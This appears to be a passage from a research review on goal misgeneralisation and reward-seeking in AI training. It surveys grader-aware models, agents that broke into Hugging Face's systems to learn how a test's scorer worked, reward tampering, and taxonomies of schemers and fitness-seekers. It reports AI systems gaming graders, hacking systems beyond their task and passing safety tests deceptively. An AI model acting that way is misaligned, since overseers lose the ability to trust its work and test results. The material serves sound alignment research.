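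- *Claude Opus 4.8* speculated early in training about what a grader might check. A monitor of its internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned grading.
- *Claude Fable 5* increasingly distinguished, in its internal activity, between tasks that were easier and harder to game. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

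The Fable result is the most informative about motives because it shows that the model used what it knew about the grader to earn reward. But in a shorter account on OpenAI's website, Højmark and colleagues describe the Opus and Fable findings as evidence of grader awareness, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

Training can also make a model's behaviour depend more on oversight without rewarding this directly, as *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) found in all three of its training environments.

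In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says they were looking for solutions. Either way, the agents wanted a passing score without doing the task as intended, but this does not show whether they valued the score for its own sake.

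### Why more varied training may not remove reward-seeking

Moving the coin in a few training levels largely fixed the CoinRun agent, but the same approach may not work on a reward-seeker. If developers change which behaviour earns reward, a reward-seeker that notices will change its behaviour to match while still seeking reward.

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 tasks, each worth one point. The grader rewards what the developers want on 990 of them and makes a predictable mistake on the other ten.

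| Policy | 990 tasks with a correct grader | 10 tasks with a mistaken grader | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do what the developers want | 990 | 0 | 990 |
| Do what the grader rewards | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |

Adding 1,000 new tasks with a correct grader would give each policy another 1,000 points, so the reward-seeker would still be ten points ahead. Correcting the ten mistakes would only bring the two policies level. Inoculation prompting, which means requesting the behaviour that the grader will reward anyway, can also reduce the conflict, but it doesn't put the reward-seeker behind.

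A reward-seeker loses points when it wrongly predicts what the grader will reward, but training may then correct its prediction without changing its objective. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that it may be easier for a model to slightly adjust its expectations about the grader than to start acting for the reasons its developers intended. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training against scheming carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

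Safety tests have the same weakness as training. The late o3 checkpoint usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a reward-seeking model could pass an honesty test if it expects testers to reward honesty.

The argument is weaker if the grader is difficult to predict. A model that must work out what each grader rewards will make mistakes, and it may spend time on this instead of the task. More varied training could then favour a model that simply does what its developers ask. Højmark and colleagues expect the opposite as models gain *situational awareness*, meaning knowledge of what they are, how developers train them and what situation they are in, because this makes the grader easier to predict.

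## Why a proxy can be easier to learn than the intended goal

The CoinRun agent could have learned to get the coin, and the o3 checkpoints could have learned to do what users want. Both goals would have earned a lot of reward, yet training moved each system towards something else. Researchers explain this by how closely a goal correlates with reward, how much reward it earns, how simple or visible it is, and how familiar the model already is with it. Each explanation has exceptions, and some of them favour the intended goal.

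### Goals that go along with reward

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) starts from the rule of thumb that, other things being equal, a model is more likely to learn a goal that correlates more consistently with reward. It describes three ways an unintended goal can correlate consistently with reward.

Graders may make the same mistake on many tasks. If people often reward answers because of their own false beliefs, a model that aims to convince them will earn more reward than one that aims to tell the truth. In a 2017 experiment, an agent was supposed to grab a ball with a claw, and people judged its attempts on video. It learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grabbing.

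A model may also learn to target the feedback mechanism, for example by trying to raise the recorded reward or lower the error that the training program computes. This can happen even when every grade is correct, because correct grades pass through the same mechanism.

Finally, reward may correlate with some feature of the tasks by accident. Many real tasks involve acquiring resources, so training might repeatedly reinforce this behaviour until the model values resources for their own sake. Ngo and colleagues compare this to people's desire for social approval, which helped our ancestors reproduce.

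| Source | Possible learned goal | Would perfect grading penalise it? | Would more varied tasks penalise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent grading errors | Convince people | Yes | Not if the errors stay the same |
| Fixation on the feedback mechanism | Raise the recorded reward | No | No |
| Accidental correlation | Acquire resources | Only on tasks where it does harm | Often |

The problem with the rule of thumb is that the intended goal also correlates with reward. If the grading is correct, that correlation is perfect, and a proxy can at best match the intended goal's score. Many irrelevant features also correlate with reward, such as the blue walls in Turner's example of the rubbish robot. A proxy can score higher than the intended goal only when there are grading errors. When the two score equally, something else has to determine which one the model learns.

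Ngo and colleagues argue that even a very capable model that understands what its developers want won't necessarily adopt that goal, because the model doesn't choose its goals. The training algorithm adjusts it towards higher reward, whatever it understands. They also cite experiments in which researchers put wrongly labelled examples in a language model's prompt. Small models mostly ignored the wrong labels, while larger ones picked up the pattern and gave more false answers. Those models were learning from a prompt and not from reward, but the result shows that a more capable model can also be better at learning the mistakes in what it is taught.

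### Goals that cause reward

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Mallen and Shlegeris, treats training as selection. When a motivation leads to actions that cause reward, the update strengthens whatever produced those actions, so the motivation gains influence. The motivation doesn't have to be a desire for reward itself, and the log-seeker is an example as long as it can't reach the log.

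If the reward is flawed, this process works against the intended goal. Suppose a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. An agent that wants reward will pass even mistaken tests and exploit the reward model's biases, so it will score higher than an agent that only wants to write correct code, which will do neither. Mallen and Shlegeris expect the problem to grow as companies train on harder tasks, which are harder to grade correctly.

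However, an agent can close this gap without becoming a reward-seeker. It might want to write correct code but also have one habit for dealing with mistaken tests and another for scoring well with the reward model. Mallen and Shlegeris call this mixture a *kludge*, and it can earn as much reward as a reward-seeker. They doubt that training will produce a very piecemeal kludge, because it would do badly on new kinds of task that its habits didn't cover, whereas a reward-seeker could work out what the new grader rewards. Each new kind of task would then strengthen reward-seeking, much as language models learn general rules of grammar because these help with more text than a memorised sentence does.

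A reader of Mallen and Shlegeris's essay pointed out that language models also memorise some of their training text word for word, and that larger models memorise more of it. Mallen and Shlegeris think a kludge could be enough if developers use only a handful of reward functions. The selection argument is therefore stronger evidence that a flawed reward will produce something other than the pure intended goal, and weaker evidence that it will produce reward-seeking in particular.

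### How reward-seeking could spread

A motivation can't gain influence if the model never acts on it, so a rare one starts at a disadvantage. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to study when reward-seeking could overcome this. On each kind of task, the model's expected reward is

p · a + (1 − p) · b

Here p is the probability that the model reasons about how to get reward, a is its average reward when it does so, and b is its average reward when it just does the task. Both a and b improve with practice, and the approach that the model uses more often improves faster. If p = σ(z), as in the earlier example of inoculation, training pushes z upwards with a strength of

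p · (1 − p) · (a − b)

Suppose p is 0.001, a is 0.9 and b is 0.5. Reasoning about reward works much better than just doing the task, but the push towards it is only about 0.0004 because the model rarely tries it. The model just does the task in 999 of every 1,000 attempts, so b rises quickly. If b reaches 0.9 before p has grown much, reasoning about reward no longer has an advantage and p stops rising.

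Suppose the model trains on 1,000 kinds of task at once. If the habit of reasoning about reward carries over completely from each kind to all the others, the pushes add up to about 0.4. If the skills for individual tasks don't carry over at all, b rises no faster than before, and reward-seeking can take over before those skills catch up.

*Physics of RL* defines the *critical diversity* as the smallest number of training environments at which reward-seeking wins. This number is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start, and each tenfold drop in its initial probability multiplies the number by about the same factor. This relationship held in simulations where the environments differed and habits carried over only between similar ones.

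Varied training largely cured the CoinRun agent of its proxy, but according to this model it could help reward-seeking to spread.

The prediction assumes that reasoning about reward gives the AI an advantage on average, and that it carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The second assumption is doubtful for skills such as arithmetic, which also generalise widely, as one reader of the essay noted. Another reader objected that the essay's model does not account for the effort of learning a skill. If a reward-seeker needs all the ordinary skills anyway, learning to reason about reward may not be worth the extra effort. The essay lists several unrealistic simplifications, including the sharp division of attempts into reward-seeking and not reward-seeking.

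Nobody has tested the prediction directly. The trend towards the grader during o3's training is consistent with it, but a single training run can't show that the variety of tasks was the cause. Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment is some evidence against it, since their models learned mostly tricks despite training on varied tasks. The essay proposes testing it by starting with a small language model, making reward-seeking useful on some tasks but not others, and measuring how well the habit and the skills carry over.

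### Simpler goals

If two goals earn the same reward, the learning method's inductive bias helps determine which one the model learns. Researchers often expect this bias to favour simple goals. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) explains the idea in terms of parameters, since "go to the end of the level" probably takes fewer to represent than "go to the end of the level and pick up the coin".

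A network with three parameters, each of which can take ten values, has 1,000 possible settings. If a goal requires one parameter to have a particular value, 100 settings will produce that goal. If another goal requires particular values for two parameters, only 10 will. An algorithm that searches for any setting with a high reward is more likely to end up at one of the 100 that produce the first goal.

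Two of Shah and colleagues' examples fit this pattern, according to the same essay. In the monster game, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. The rule "collect shields and apples" is simpler than "collect apples, and shields while there are monsters". The tree-chopping agent first learned to chop whatever it could, and only later learned to stop when few trees were left.

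These examples fit the argument but don't rule out other explanations. A reader suggested that the goal a network learns depends on the order in which it learns things, rather than on how many settings produce each goal. On this view, the tree-chopping agent learned the simple rule first because the complicated one didn't help clumsy agents.

It is also hard to say which goal is simpler. Redwood Research considers reward-seeking simple because one goal applies to every task. But a reward-seeker needs some concept of a grader and a way to work out what each one rewards, so the network has to represent much more than a short description of the goal suggests. A collection of habits takes up more of the network but may be quicker to use, since the model doesn't have to reason about the grader each time. If training favours fast computation as well as simple goals, the preference for speed could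 counteract the preference for simplicity.

Simplicity can also make the intended goal easier to learn than a proxy. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it also followed instructions in French. Ngo and colleagues suggest that "follow instructions" may be a simpler goal than "follow instructions in English". A model with the narrower goal would have earned the same reward on English prompts, but InstructGPT learned something closer to what its developers wanted.

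### More visible features

A network may also learn a feature because it is easy to detect. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, it later chose a yellow gem over a red line. One possible explanation is that pixels encode colour directly, whereas the agent has to learn to recognise shapes. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to test this explanation.

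They first noticed that the two objects had not been equally visible. The agent sees a shrunken version of the screen, in which the line disappeared about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. They therefore built small mazes in which both objects were always visible and neither could block the way to the other. Training an agent in these mazes took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours.

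Researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in their random seeds, which determined the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Each agent ran through the same 1,000 test mazes.

| Choice in the test | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Most strongly preferred the gem |
| Green line or yellow gem | Many preferred the line, others the gem |
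| Blue line or yellow gem | Some became much worse at reaching either object |

Changing the line from red to green affected the agents' behaviour, which a simple preference for colour over shape would not explain. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the difference to how the agent receives its picture, as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line shows up in both of those grids, and an agent can learn to find it in either. An agent that relies on the red grid then sees only the yellow gem, while one that relies on the green grid also sees the green line and may go for it.

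Nothing in the training task made one grid a better choice than the other. When the researchers trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds and offered them a choice between a red line and a green one, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Differences in these preferences accounted for about 56% of the variation in how often the agents chose the yellow gem over the red line, so the choice of grid explains much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour.

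In another experiment, 512 agents were trained to reach a white line, which shows up in all three grids. Only one of them both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Developers who train a large language model once can't see how it would have turned out with another random seed, so they may mistake an accident of one run for a general tendency.

Brown and Young found that shape usually outweighed colour, though this depended on the particular features. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds. To describe such differences, Brown and Young fitted a model that gives each feature a strength: 8.9 for a cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for a diamond and 1.6 for black, the colour of the maze walls. These strengths come from one kind of network and one set of pictures, so they don't show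 that shape is generally easier to learn than colour.

### What the model has already learned

In Brown and Young's model, a feature's strength acts like a learning speed. Training increases the value the agent puts on each feature of its goal, in proportion to that feature's strength, until the agent values the whole object enough to pursue it. If earlier training has already made one feature valuable, the other gains less value.

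A simplified calculation shows the effect. It sets the whole object's target value at 1, starts every feature at zero, and leaves out how training on one feature can affect others.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamonds | Value of crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.34 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Red diamond only | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

An agent that has already learned to value red needs to value crosses only a little before it will pursue a red cross. It therefore ends up valuing red much more than it would if it had been trained on the red cross from the start. It also still values diamonds, since training on the red cross doesn't discourage this. Brown and Young observed the same pattern in their trained agents.

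The full model was fitted to 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distracting second object in the maze. In about 88% of the clear cases, it correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often. A version that used only the last stage of training was right in 77%, while one that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model. An agent's earlier training therefore matters a great deal, though the order usually matters much less.

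A language model first learns to predict vast amounts of text, in a stage called pretraining. Mallen and Shlegeris think pretraining still strongly influences how current models behave after reinforcement learning. Unlike a game agent, which has to learn what a coin is, a language model has read about honesty, good customer service and correct code, so it may only need to connect its behaviour to an idea it already has.

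Pretraining teaches models about reward as well as about intended goals such as honesty, and models have often read about their own developers too. Ngo and colleagues asked an early version of GPT-4 questions about itself, including its architecture and training, and it answered 85% of them correctly. Pretraining therefore makes both the intended goal and reward-seeking easier to learn, and it is unclear which benefits more. Developers can make the intended goal more prominent by training a model on descriptions of how they want it to behave. But a model can know about honesty or reward without pursuing it.

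### How a few errors can outweigh simplicity

A calculation with invented numbers can combine these arguments. Suppose a learning method gives each goal a prior probability and updates it on the training data, as an ideal statistician would. Each extra bit needed to represent a goal halves its prior probability.

The model trains on 100,000 episodes, and the graders make a mistake in 1% of them. The mistakes follow a pattern, so a reward-seeker can predict them, but a model with the intended goal does what the graders should have rewarded. Each mistake costs the intended goal 0.05 bits. This means that the behaviour that earned the reward was about 3.5% more probable under reward-seeking, since 2^0.05 is about 1.035. If reward-seeking takes k more bits to represent than the intended goal, its final advantage in bits is

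(number of predictable errors × bits per error) − k

With 1,000 errors, this is 50 − k, so reward-seeking is more probable if it takes fewer than 50 extra bits to represent. The next table shows its advantage in bits for other error rates. A positive number means reward-seeking is more probable, and 10 bits correspond to odds of about 1,000 to 1.

| Error rate | k = 20 | k = 40 | k = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
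| 1% | +30 | +10 | −10 |
| 0.1% | −15 | −35 | −55 |
| No errors | −20 | −40 | −60 |

A 3.5% difference would be hard to notice in a single episode, but the evidence from the errors accumulates, while the bits needed to represent the goal are counted only once. Training for twice as long with the same error rate would raise the threshold from 50 bits to 100. Adding only correctly graded episodes would leave the threshold unchanged. Errors with no pattern wouldn't help the reward-seeker either, because it couldn't predict them.

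Without grading errors, the outcome depends only on the prior. The intended goal wins every case in the last row because the table assumes it is simpler. If reward-seeking were simpler (negative k), it would win even with perfect grading.

Pretraining can make k much smaller. Suppose a model already has about a million ideas, all equally prominent. Picking out any one of them takes 20 bits, because 2^20 is about a million. If both "what the developers want" and "what the grader rewards" are among them, k is zero, so a single predictable error slightly favours the proxy. If "what the developers want" is 1,000 times more prominent than "what the grader rewards", k is about 10 and it takes 200 errors to cancel the intended goal's advantage.

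### Where real training differs from the calculation

The ideal statistician considers every goal at once and reaches the same answer whatever order the evidence comes in. Training changes one network a little at a time from its starting point, so the order of the evidence can affect what the network learns. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) describes "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which the strategies that a model happens to try first earn reward, so it uses them more and gets better at them. A strategy that would have earned more in the end may never catch up.

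A real model could also learn the intended goal with one exception, such as writing the expected answer into the code when a test is clearly wrong. Suppose reward-seeking takes 40 extra bits in the example, which gives it an advantage of 10 bits over the pure intended goal. If the exception takes 15 bits to represent and covers 900 of the 1,000 errors, it gains 45 bits. The goal with the exception would then be 30 bits ahead of the pure intended goal and 20 bits ahead of reward-seeking. Many unrelated errors would require more exceptions, which would again favour reward-seeking.

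Training may change what a model believes instead of what it wants. If a coding agent loses reward for refusing to hard-code the answer that a mistaken test expects, it might conclude that its developers like hard-coded answers, rather than start to want reward. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that these two outcomes would lead to different behaviour if the developers then convinced the model that they didn't want hard-coded answers. A model that wanted to please its developers should stop, while one that wanted reward should carry on wherever it still expected the grader to reward such answers.

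Training also stops before a model behaves optimally. Mallen and Shlegeris compare a model's motivations to a random draw from the final probabilities, so a particular model may not get the most probable goal. The prior is also uncertain. A reader of their essay objected that counting the goals that fit the training record means little unless one knows which goals neural networks tend to learn. Nobody can currently measure k for a real language model, or say how large the penalty is, in bits, for each grading error.

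*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) raises the possibility that a capable model may reflect on its motivations and revise them, and that models that share memories may pass ideas on to one another. It suggests that reflection could be the main cause of an AI's motivations, just as people's motivations owe much to culture and not only to what helped their ancestors survive. If so, how well a goal performs in training might be a poor guide to whether the model still has it after years of use.

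### The case for the intended goal

Some researchers think that language models are likely to learn the intended goal, or something close to it. They argue that before reinforcement learning begins, pretraining has already given a model a good concept of following directions and respecting ethical limits. Developers can also state what they want in the prompt from the first episode. Training then has to strengthen the connection between an instruction and an existing concept, which should be easier than building a new goal.

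The order of learning matters. Suppose a model tries to do what its developers want before it knows much about how they train it. Its understanding of what they want will have flaws. For instance, it may think that respecting a person's privacy means never mentioning their name. When this mistake lowers its reward, the easiest correction is to improve its idea of privacy. It has no separate goal to protect, so its errors should shrink as training continues.

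A model that had already learned to seek reward would also learn what its developers mean by privacy, but only to predict its grader's judgements. Better understanding would then improve its behaviour in training without changing its goal. The hopeful argument therefore depends on the model learning the intended goal before it learns to seek reward. That seems plausible for a model that has just learned to predict text, because most of the text it has read isn't about its own situation, and predicting the next word doesn't require a plan for getting reward.

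This part of the argument was more convincing when language models knew little about themselves, but the o3 checkpoints reasoned about their graders. Even so, a model can know what a grader is without habitually trying to please it. If its first successful attempts come from trying to help the user, the rich-get-richer effect could strengthen that motive before reward-seeking is reinforced much.

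The hopeful argument also holds only if most grades are correct. If a model loses reward for a correct answer, improving its idea of correctness won't help it earn that reward. It must learn an exception, change its beliefs about what the developers want, or start to pay attention to the grader. A few accidental errors might do little harm, but a model can learn a persistent pattern of errors.

A model can't learn from an action it never takes. Suppose a cheat would always earn full reward, but the model has only a one in 10 million chance of trying it in any episode. Over a million episodes, there is about a 90% chance that the model will never try it. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish training without trying some of the cheats that would have earned them more reward. If graders catch and penalise a few crude cheats early on, the model may also stop cheating and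 never find a subtler version that they would have missed.

Anthropic's model rarely found the cheats in its coding tasks without help, but Yudelson and Ivanov's models found theirs by trial and error, so developers can't rely on models failing to find cheats. A more capable model may also think of a cheat by reasoning about the grader rather than by chance.

In *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers could encourage a model to act for good reasons without making it give up any reward. This is possible because a model can explore different reasons for the same action as well as different actions. For example, it might write correct code because it wants to help, because it enjoys solving problems or because it wants a high score, and the grader gives all three the same reward. Riché and colleagues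 think this approach would avoid some of the problems that arise when developers stop a model from doing what earns the most reward. Inoculation prompting may work partly in this way.

Developers can also test a model and change its training before release. For example, they might expose a reward-seeker by honestly offering it reward for doing harm. Testing adds a second kind of selection, which can favour the intended goal even where the training reward doesn't. However, repeated testing can also favour models that hide what they want, including some that researchers classify as fitness-seekers or schemers.

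A model can also learn the intended goal alongside others. Ngo and colleagues accept that a model with some bad goals might also learn good ones that prevent serious harm, but they doubt that this would make a very capable model safe. Suppose a model wants both to be honest and to make as much money as possible, and its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours. The more ways it can think of to make money, the more likely it is to find one that counts as honest by its own standard but not by ours. The maze agent that valued both the cheese and the corner could only choose between two places, so it had few ways to pursue its second goal by getting around the first.

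Researchers could test how much grading errors matter by training copies of one language model on the same tasks with grading error rates of 0%, 0.1% and 1%. They would need several random seeds for each rate, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents varied so much. Then they could give the copies opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. If the calculation in bits is roughly right, the models' tendency to do what they believe the grader rewards should rise with the number of predictable errors, but not with the number of random ones.

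## How researchers classify these failures

Researchers classify these failures mainly by where in training the error entered and what goal the trained model pursues. Both are fairly clear for a game agent that runs past a coin, but much less clear for a model whose goal is reward itself, because that goal matches the training signal perfectly and the model may still do things its designers would hate.

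### Errors in the reward and errors in learning

Shah and colleagues compare three objectives. The ideal objective is the behaviour the designers want, the design objective is the score they use in training, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes what the model does. *Outer misalignment*, or specification gaming, occurs when the score differs from what the designers want. *Inner misalignment*, or goal misgeneralisation, occurs when the model's behaviour departs from the score.

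A company that wants long-run value but rewards its agent for revenue has an outer alignment problem. It has an inner alignment problem if it rewards long-run value but the agent learns to pursue revenue anyway.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced both terms but gave inner alignment a narrower meaning. It applied the term to *mesa-optimisers*, which are trained models that search through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an internal objective. A mesa-optimiser is inner-aligned if this internal objective matches the training objective. Some trained networks may use learned responses without searching, so the CoinRun agent is inner-misaligned in this sense only if its network searches when choosing moves. Shah and colleagues dropped the search requirement, so they can classify the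 agent from its behaviour.

Google DeepMind uses the same division in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The paper classes Denison and colleagues' experiment with a language model as a combination of both types of failure. The early tasks mistakenly rewarded flattering users, and the model generalised from this to tampering with its own reward code in a task it had never trained on.

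*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that reward tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. This is compatible with DeepMind's label, which covers the whole experiment, not only the tampering.

### How a wrong objective can fit the training record

Hubinger and colleagues use *pseudo-alignment* for an internal objective that agrees with the training objective on past data but not everywhere. They describe several kinds, using a cleaning robot as an example:

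- *Side-effect alignment.* The robot wants to sweep dusty floors, and clean floors are a side effect. If it finds a way to scatter the dust again, it will do so in order to keep sweeping.
- *Instrumental alignment.* The robot wants dust in its vacuum cleaner, and cleaning the floor is the easiest way to get it. If it comes across a potted plant, it may vacuum up the soil.
- *Approximate alignment.* The network can't represent the training objective exactly, so it learns something close to it.
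- *Suboptimality alignment.* The robot wants as little stuff as possible to exist, and wrongly believes that vacuuming destroys dirt. It cleans well until it learns the truth.

Side-effect and instrumental alignment are both forms of *proxy alignment*, but they differ in the direction of cause and effect. The CoinRun agent is a case of side-effect alignment, because running to the end of the level caused it to touch the coin until the researchers moved the coin. The log-seeker is a case of instrumental alignment, because earning reward causes a high number to appear in the log. The agent no longer needs to earn reward once it finds an easier way to raise the number.

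In the general case, a third factor causes both the proxy and the reward. For instance, real sales raise both a company's reported revenue and its long-run value.

Suboptimality alignment is troubling because the model stops behaving well when its knowledge improves. Further testing at the same level of ability would not reveal the problem.

### Saints, reward-seekers and schemers

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, classifies models by what they want and by whether they play the "training game". A model plays this game if it understands how its training works and deliberately aims for reward. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. Carlsmith's four classes would then look like this:

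| Class | What the model wants | Why it collects coins in training |
|---|---|---|
| Training saint | Gold coins | It wants them |
| Misgeneralised non-training-gamer | Anything gold | Coins are the only gold things around |
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | Reward in the current episode | Coins bring reward |
| Schemer | Something else, such as more computing power | High reward will help it or other AIs gain power later |

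If someone adds gold cupcakes that are easier to reach than the coins, only the model whose goal is to get anything gold will pursue them. The others will keep collecting coins as long as they predict that the developers will reward coins and find no better way to achieve their goals.

A training saint pursues whatever its developers reward, so it isn't necessarily good. Reward-seekers can differ in which stage of the reward process they care about. Carlsmith expects real models to have a mix of these motives.

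### Six hypotheses about one AI

Kokotajlo's *AI Goals Forecast* divides Agent-3's possible goals into finer categories. The table shows how likely Kokotajlo and two colleagues, Thomas and Eli, thought it was that each kind of goal would be prominent. The last two rows are ways of combining goals.

| Hypothesis | Kokotajlo | Thomas | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals in the developers' written rules | 25% | 5% | 40% |
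| Goals the developers intend | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies and generally useful goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other goals | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Different goals in different situations | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Several goals weighed against each other | 40% | 90% | 80% |

Written rules differ from their writers' intentions because even a thousand-page document will have gaps and unintended consequences, as legal codes do. When the two conflict, Agent-3 follows the document under the first hypothesis and the writers' intentions under the second.

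The third hypothesis covers an AI that is aligned in some ways but not in others. Its developers may tell it to always be honest, but it may earn more reward by counting true but misleading statements as honest. Training may also be more reliable at teaching it to finish tasks than at teaching it to be honest, because graders can check more easily whether a task is finished. The "other" category includes goals that an AI picks up from science fiction or reaches by reasoning about ethics.

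The forecasters disagree most about reward, where the highest estimate is ten times the lowest. But all three think it is at least 80% likely that Agent-3 will have different goals in different situations. For example, it might pursue reward in 95% of cases but follow the written rules in the 5% where those rules are completely explicit. A test built around explicit rules would then misrepresent how it usually behaves.

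### Fitness-seekers

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* develops Mallen's earlier model of how training selects motivations. In that model, actions lead to reward, reward leads to influence over the AI's behaviour in deployment, and this influence may have further consequences. The classification depends on which part of this chain the AI wants:

- A *fitness-seeker* wants influence in deployment, or something that comes shortly before it in the chain, such as reward.
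- A *schemer* wants something that its influence in deployment could bring about.
- A *kludge*, or mixture of narrower motives, wants things that come earlier in the chain.

Reward-seekers are therefore only one kind of fitness-seeker. A *deployment influence-seeker* wants to be the model that people use, and will give up reward if necessary. A *return-on-the-action seeker* cares only about the rewards that follow a single action. At step t, this return is

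Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. Suppose γ is 1 and an agent earns 5 at its first step and 2 at its second. The return on the first action is 7, but the return on the second is only 2, because the reward of 5 has already come.

Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of an episode. Every action then has the same return, apart from any discounting, so an agent that cares about the return on each action behaves like one that cares about the whole episode. The first kind of agent might still be safer, because seizing control would take many actions, and the agent would have to choose each one to increase the returns on the others. Redwood Research does not rely on this, since an agent that gained control of the reward could easily reward the earlier actions that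 had helped it do so.

### The cases under each scheme

The next table applies these definitions to the report's main cases. The people who devised the schemes did not discuss most of these cases, so some of the classifications are debatable.

| Case | Where the error entered | Fit with the training objective | Carlsmith's classes | The six hypotheses | Fitness-seeker, schemer or kludge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
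| CoinRun agent | Learning | Side-effect alignment | Misgeneralised | Proxy | Narrow motive |
| Revenue agent, trained on long-run value | Learning | Proxy alignment | Misgeneralised | Proxy | Narrow motive |
| Revenue agent, trained on revenue | Reward | Full match | Training saint | Written goal or reward | Close to a reward-seeker |
| Log-seeker | Learning | Instrumental alignment | Reward-seeker, broadly | Reward, broadly | None of the three |
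| Agent that wants the number used in updates | Disputed | Full match | Reward-seeker or schemer | Reward | Fitness-seeker |
| Model that went from flattery to changing its reward | Both | Unclear | Misgeneralised or reward-seeker | Proxy or reward | Kludge or fitness-seeker |
| Models that took on a "cheater" persona | Both | Unclear | Misgeneralised | Other | None of the three |
| Anthropic's model trained to please its reward model | Planted on purpose | Unclear | Reward-seeker | Reward | Fitness-seeker |
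| Late o3 checkpoint | Disputed | Unclear | Reward-seeker or schemer | Reward | Fitness-seeker or schemer |

The schemes describe the revenue agent that a company trained on revenue differently. Both descriptions are accurate, but Carlsmith's sounds much more reassuring. In his scheme, the agent is a "training saint" because it wants exactly what the company rewarded. By Redwood Research's definition, it is almost a reward-seeker, because "do well by the training criteria" is so close to reward.

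They also classify the log-seeker differently. It is a reward-seeker under Carlsmith's definition, which includes models whose goal is to change numbers in a database. But it is not a fitness-seeker, because training selects against it whenever it can edit the log.

Carlsmith's classification also depends on when a model seeks reward. Cohen's agent, which guards its camera for a million years, seeks reward far beyond the current episode, so Carlsmith would not count it as a reward-on-the-episode seeker. It would be a schemer if it behaved well in training to gain power and collect more reward later, even though its final goal is still reward.

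### A model that wants reward itself

In *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), Byrnes shows why it is awkward to call an agent inner-aligned when it wants the number used in training updates, even though it seems to have learned the training objective perfectly. Byrnes considers an agent whose value function estimates how good each plan is and so determines what the agent does. For this agent, outer alignment means that the reward reflects what the designers want, and inner alignment means that the value function correctly predicts the reward a plan would bring.

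Suppose doing a task brings a reward of 0.8, while hacking into the reward system brings 1. If the value function is accurate, it gives hacking the higher value and the agent hacks. If it wrongly gives hacking a value of 0, the agent does the task but is inner-misaligned by definition. A designer who wants the task done would prefer the agent with the mistaken value function.

Byrnes concludes that designers should judge an update by whether it brings the agent's values closer to what the designers intended. An update that teaches the agent how much reward it would really get from hacking improves its predictions but worsens its behaviour, so designers should try to prevent such updates.

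Shah and colleagues faced a related difficulty with InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting. One can try to resolve it by asking how the people rating the answers would have reacted to a polite refusal. If they would have preferred the refusal, their feedback was right and the model misgeneralised. If they would have preferred the advice, the feedback was wrong and the failure was specification gaming. This test also applies to situations that never came up in training, because it asks what feedback people would have given.

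This test works well for the CoinRun agent, which would have earned nothing for reaching the end without the coin. It is less decisive for an agent that writes a 1 into the reward variable, because the label depends on whether "feedback" means the designers' judgement or the number used in the update. The designers would have given that action a 0, which suggests goal misgeneralisation, but the update would have used a 1, which suggests a flaw in the reward.

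Carlsmith avoids part of the problem by separating the reward process from what it rewards. He defines the specified goal as whatever the process would reward across many situations if nobody tampered with the process. For the gold-coin model, that goal is getting coins. A training saint and a reward-seeker then have different goals even if they score the same in training. Carlsmith admits that the boundary between the process and what it rewards can be blurry.

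On the same grounds, Carlsmith objects that Hubinger's later classification has no obvious place for a reward-seeker. It includes models that want the coins and models that only pretend to want them, but not models that want the reward for getting them. Hubinger replied that if the goal in the example is human approval instead of coins, a model that wants approval is the reward-seeker. Carlsmith prefers to define the specified goal as what people approve *of*, such as honesty.

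In a hypothetical example from Shah and colleagues, developers train an AI to write changes to software, and programmers accept good changes by clicking a "merge" button. The AI learns to seek clicks, at first by writing useful code and later by hacking into banks and bribing people to click. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, even though the clicks are part of how people approve and reward the AI's work.

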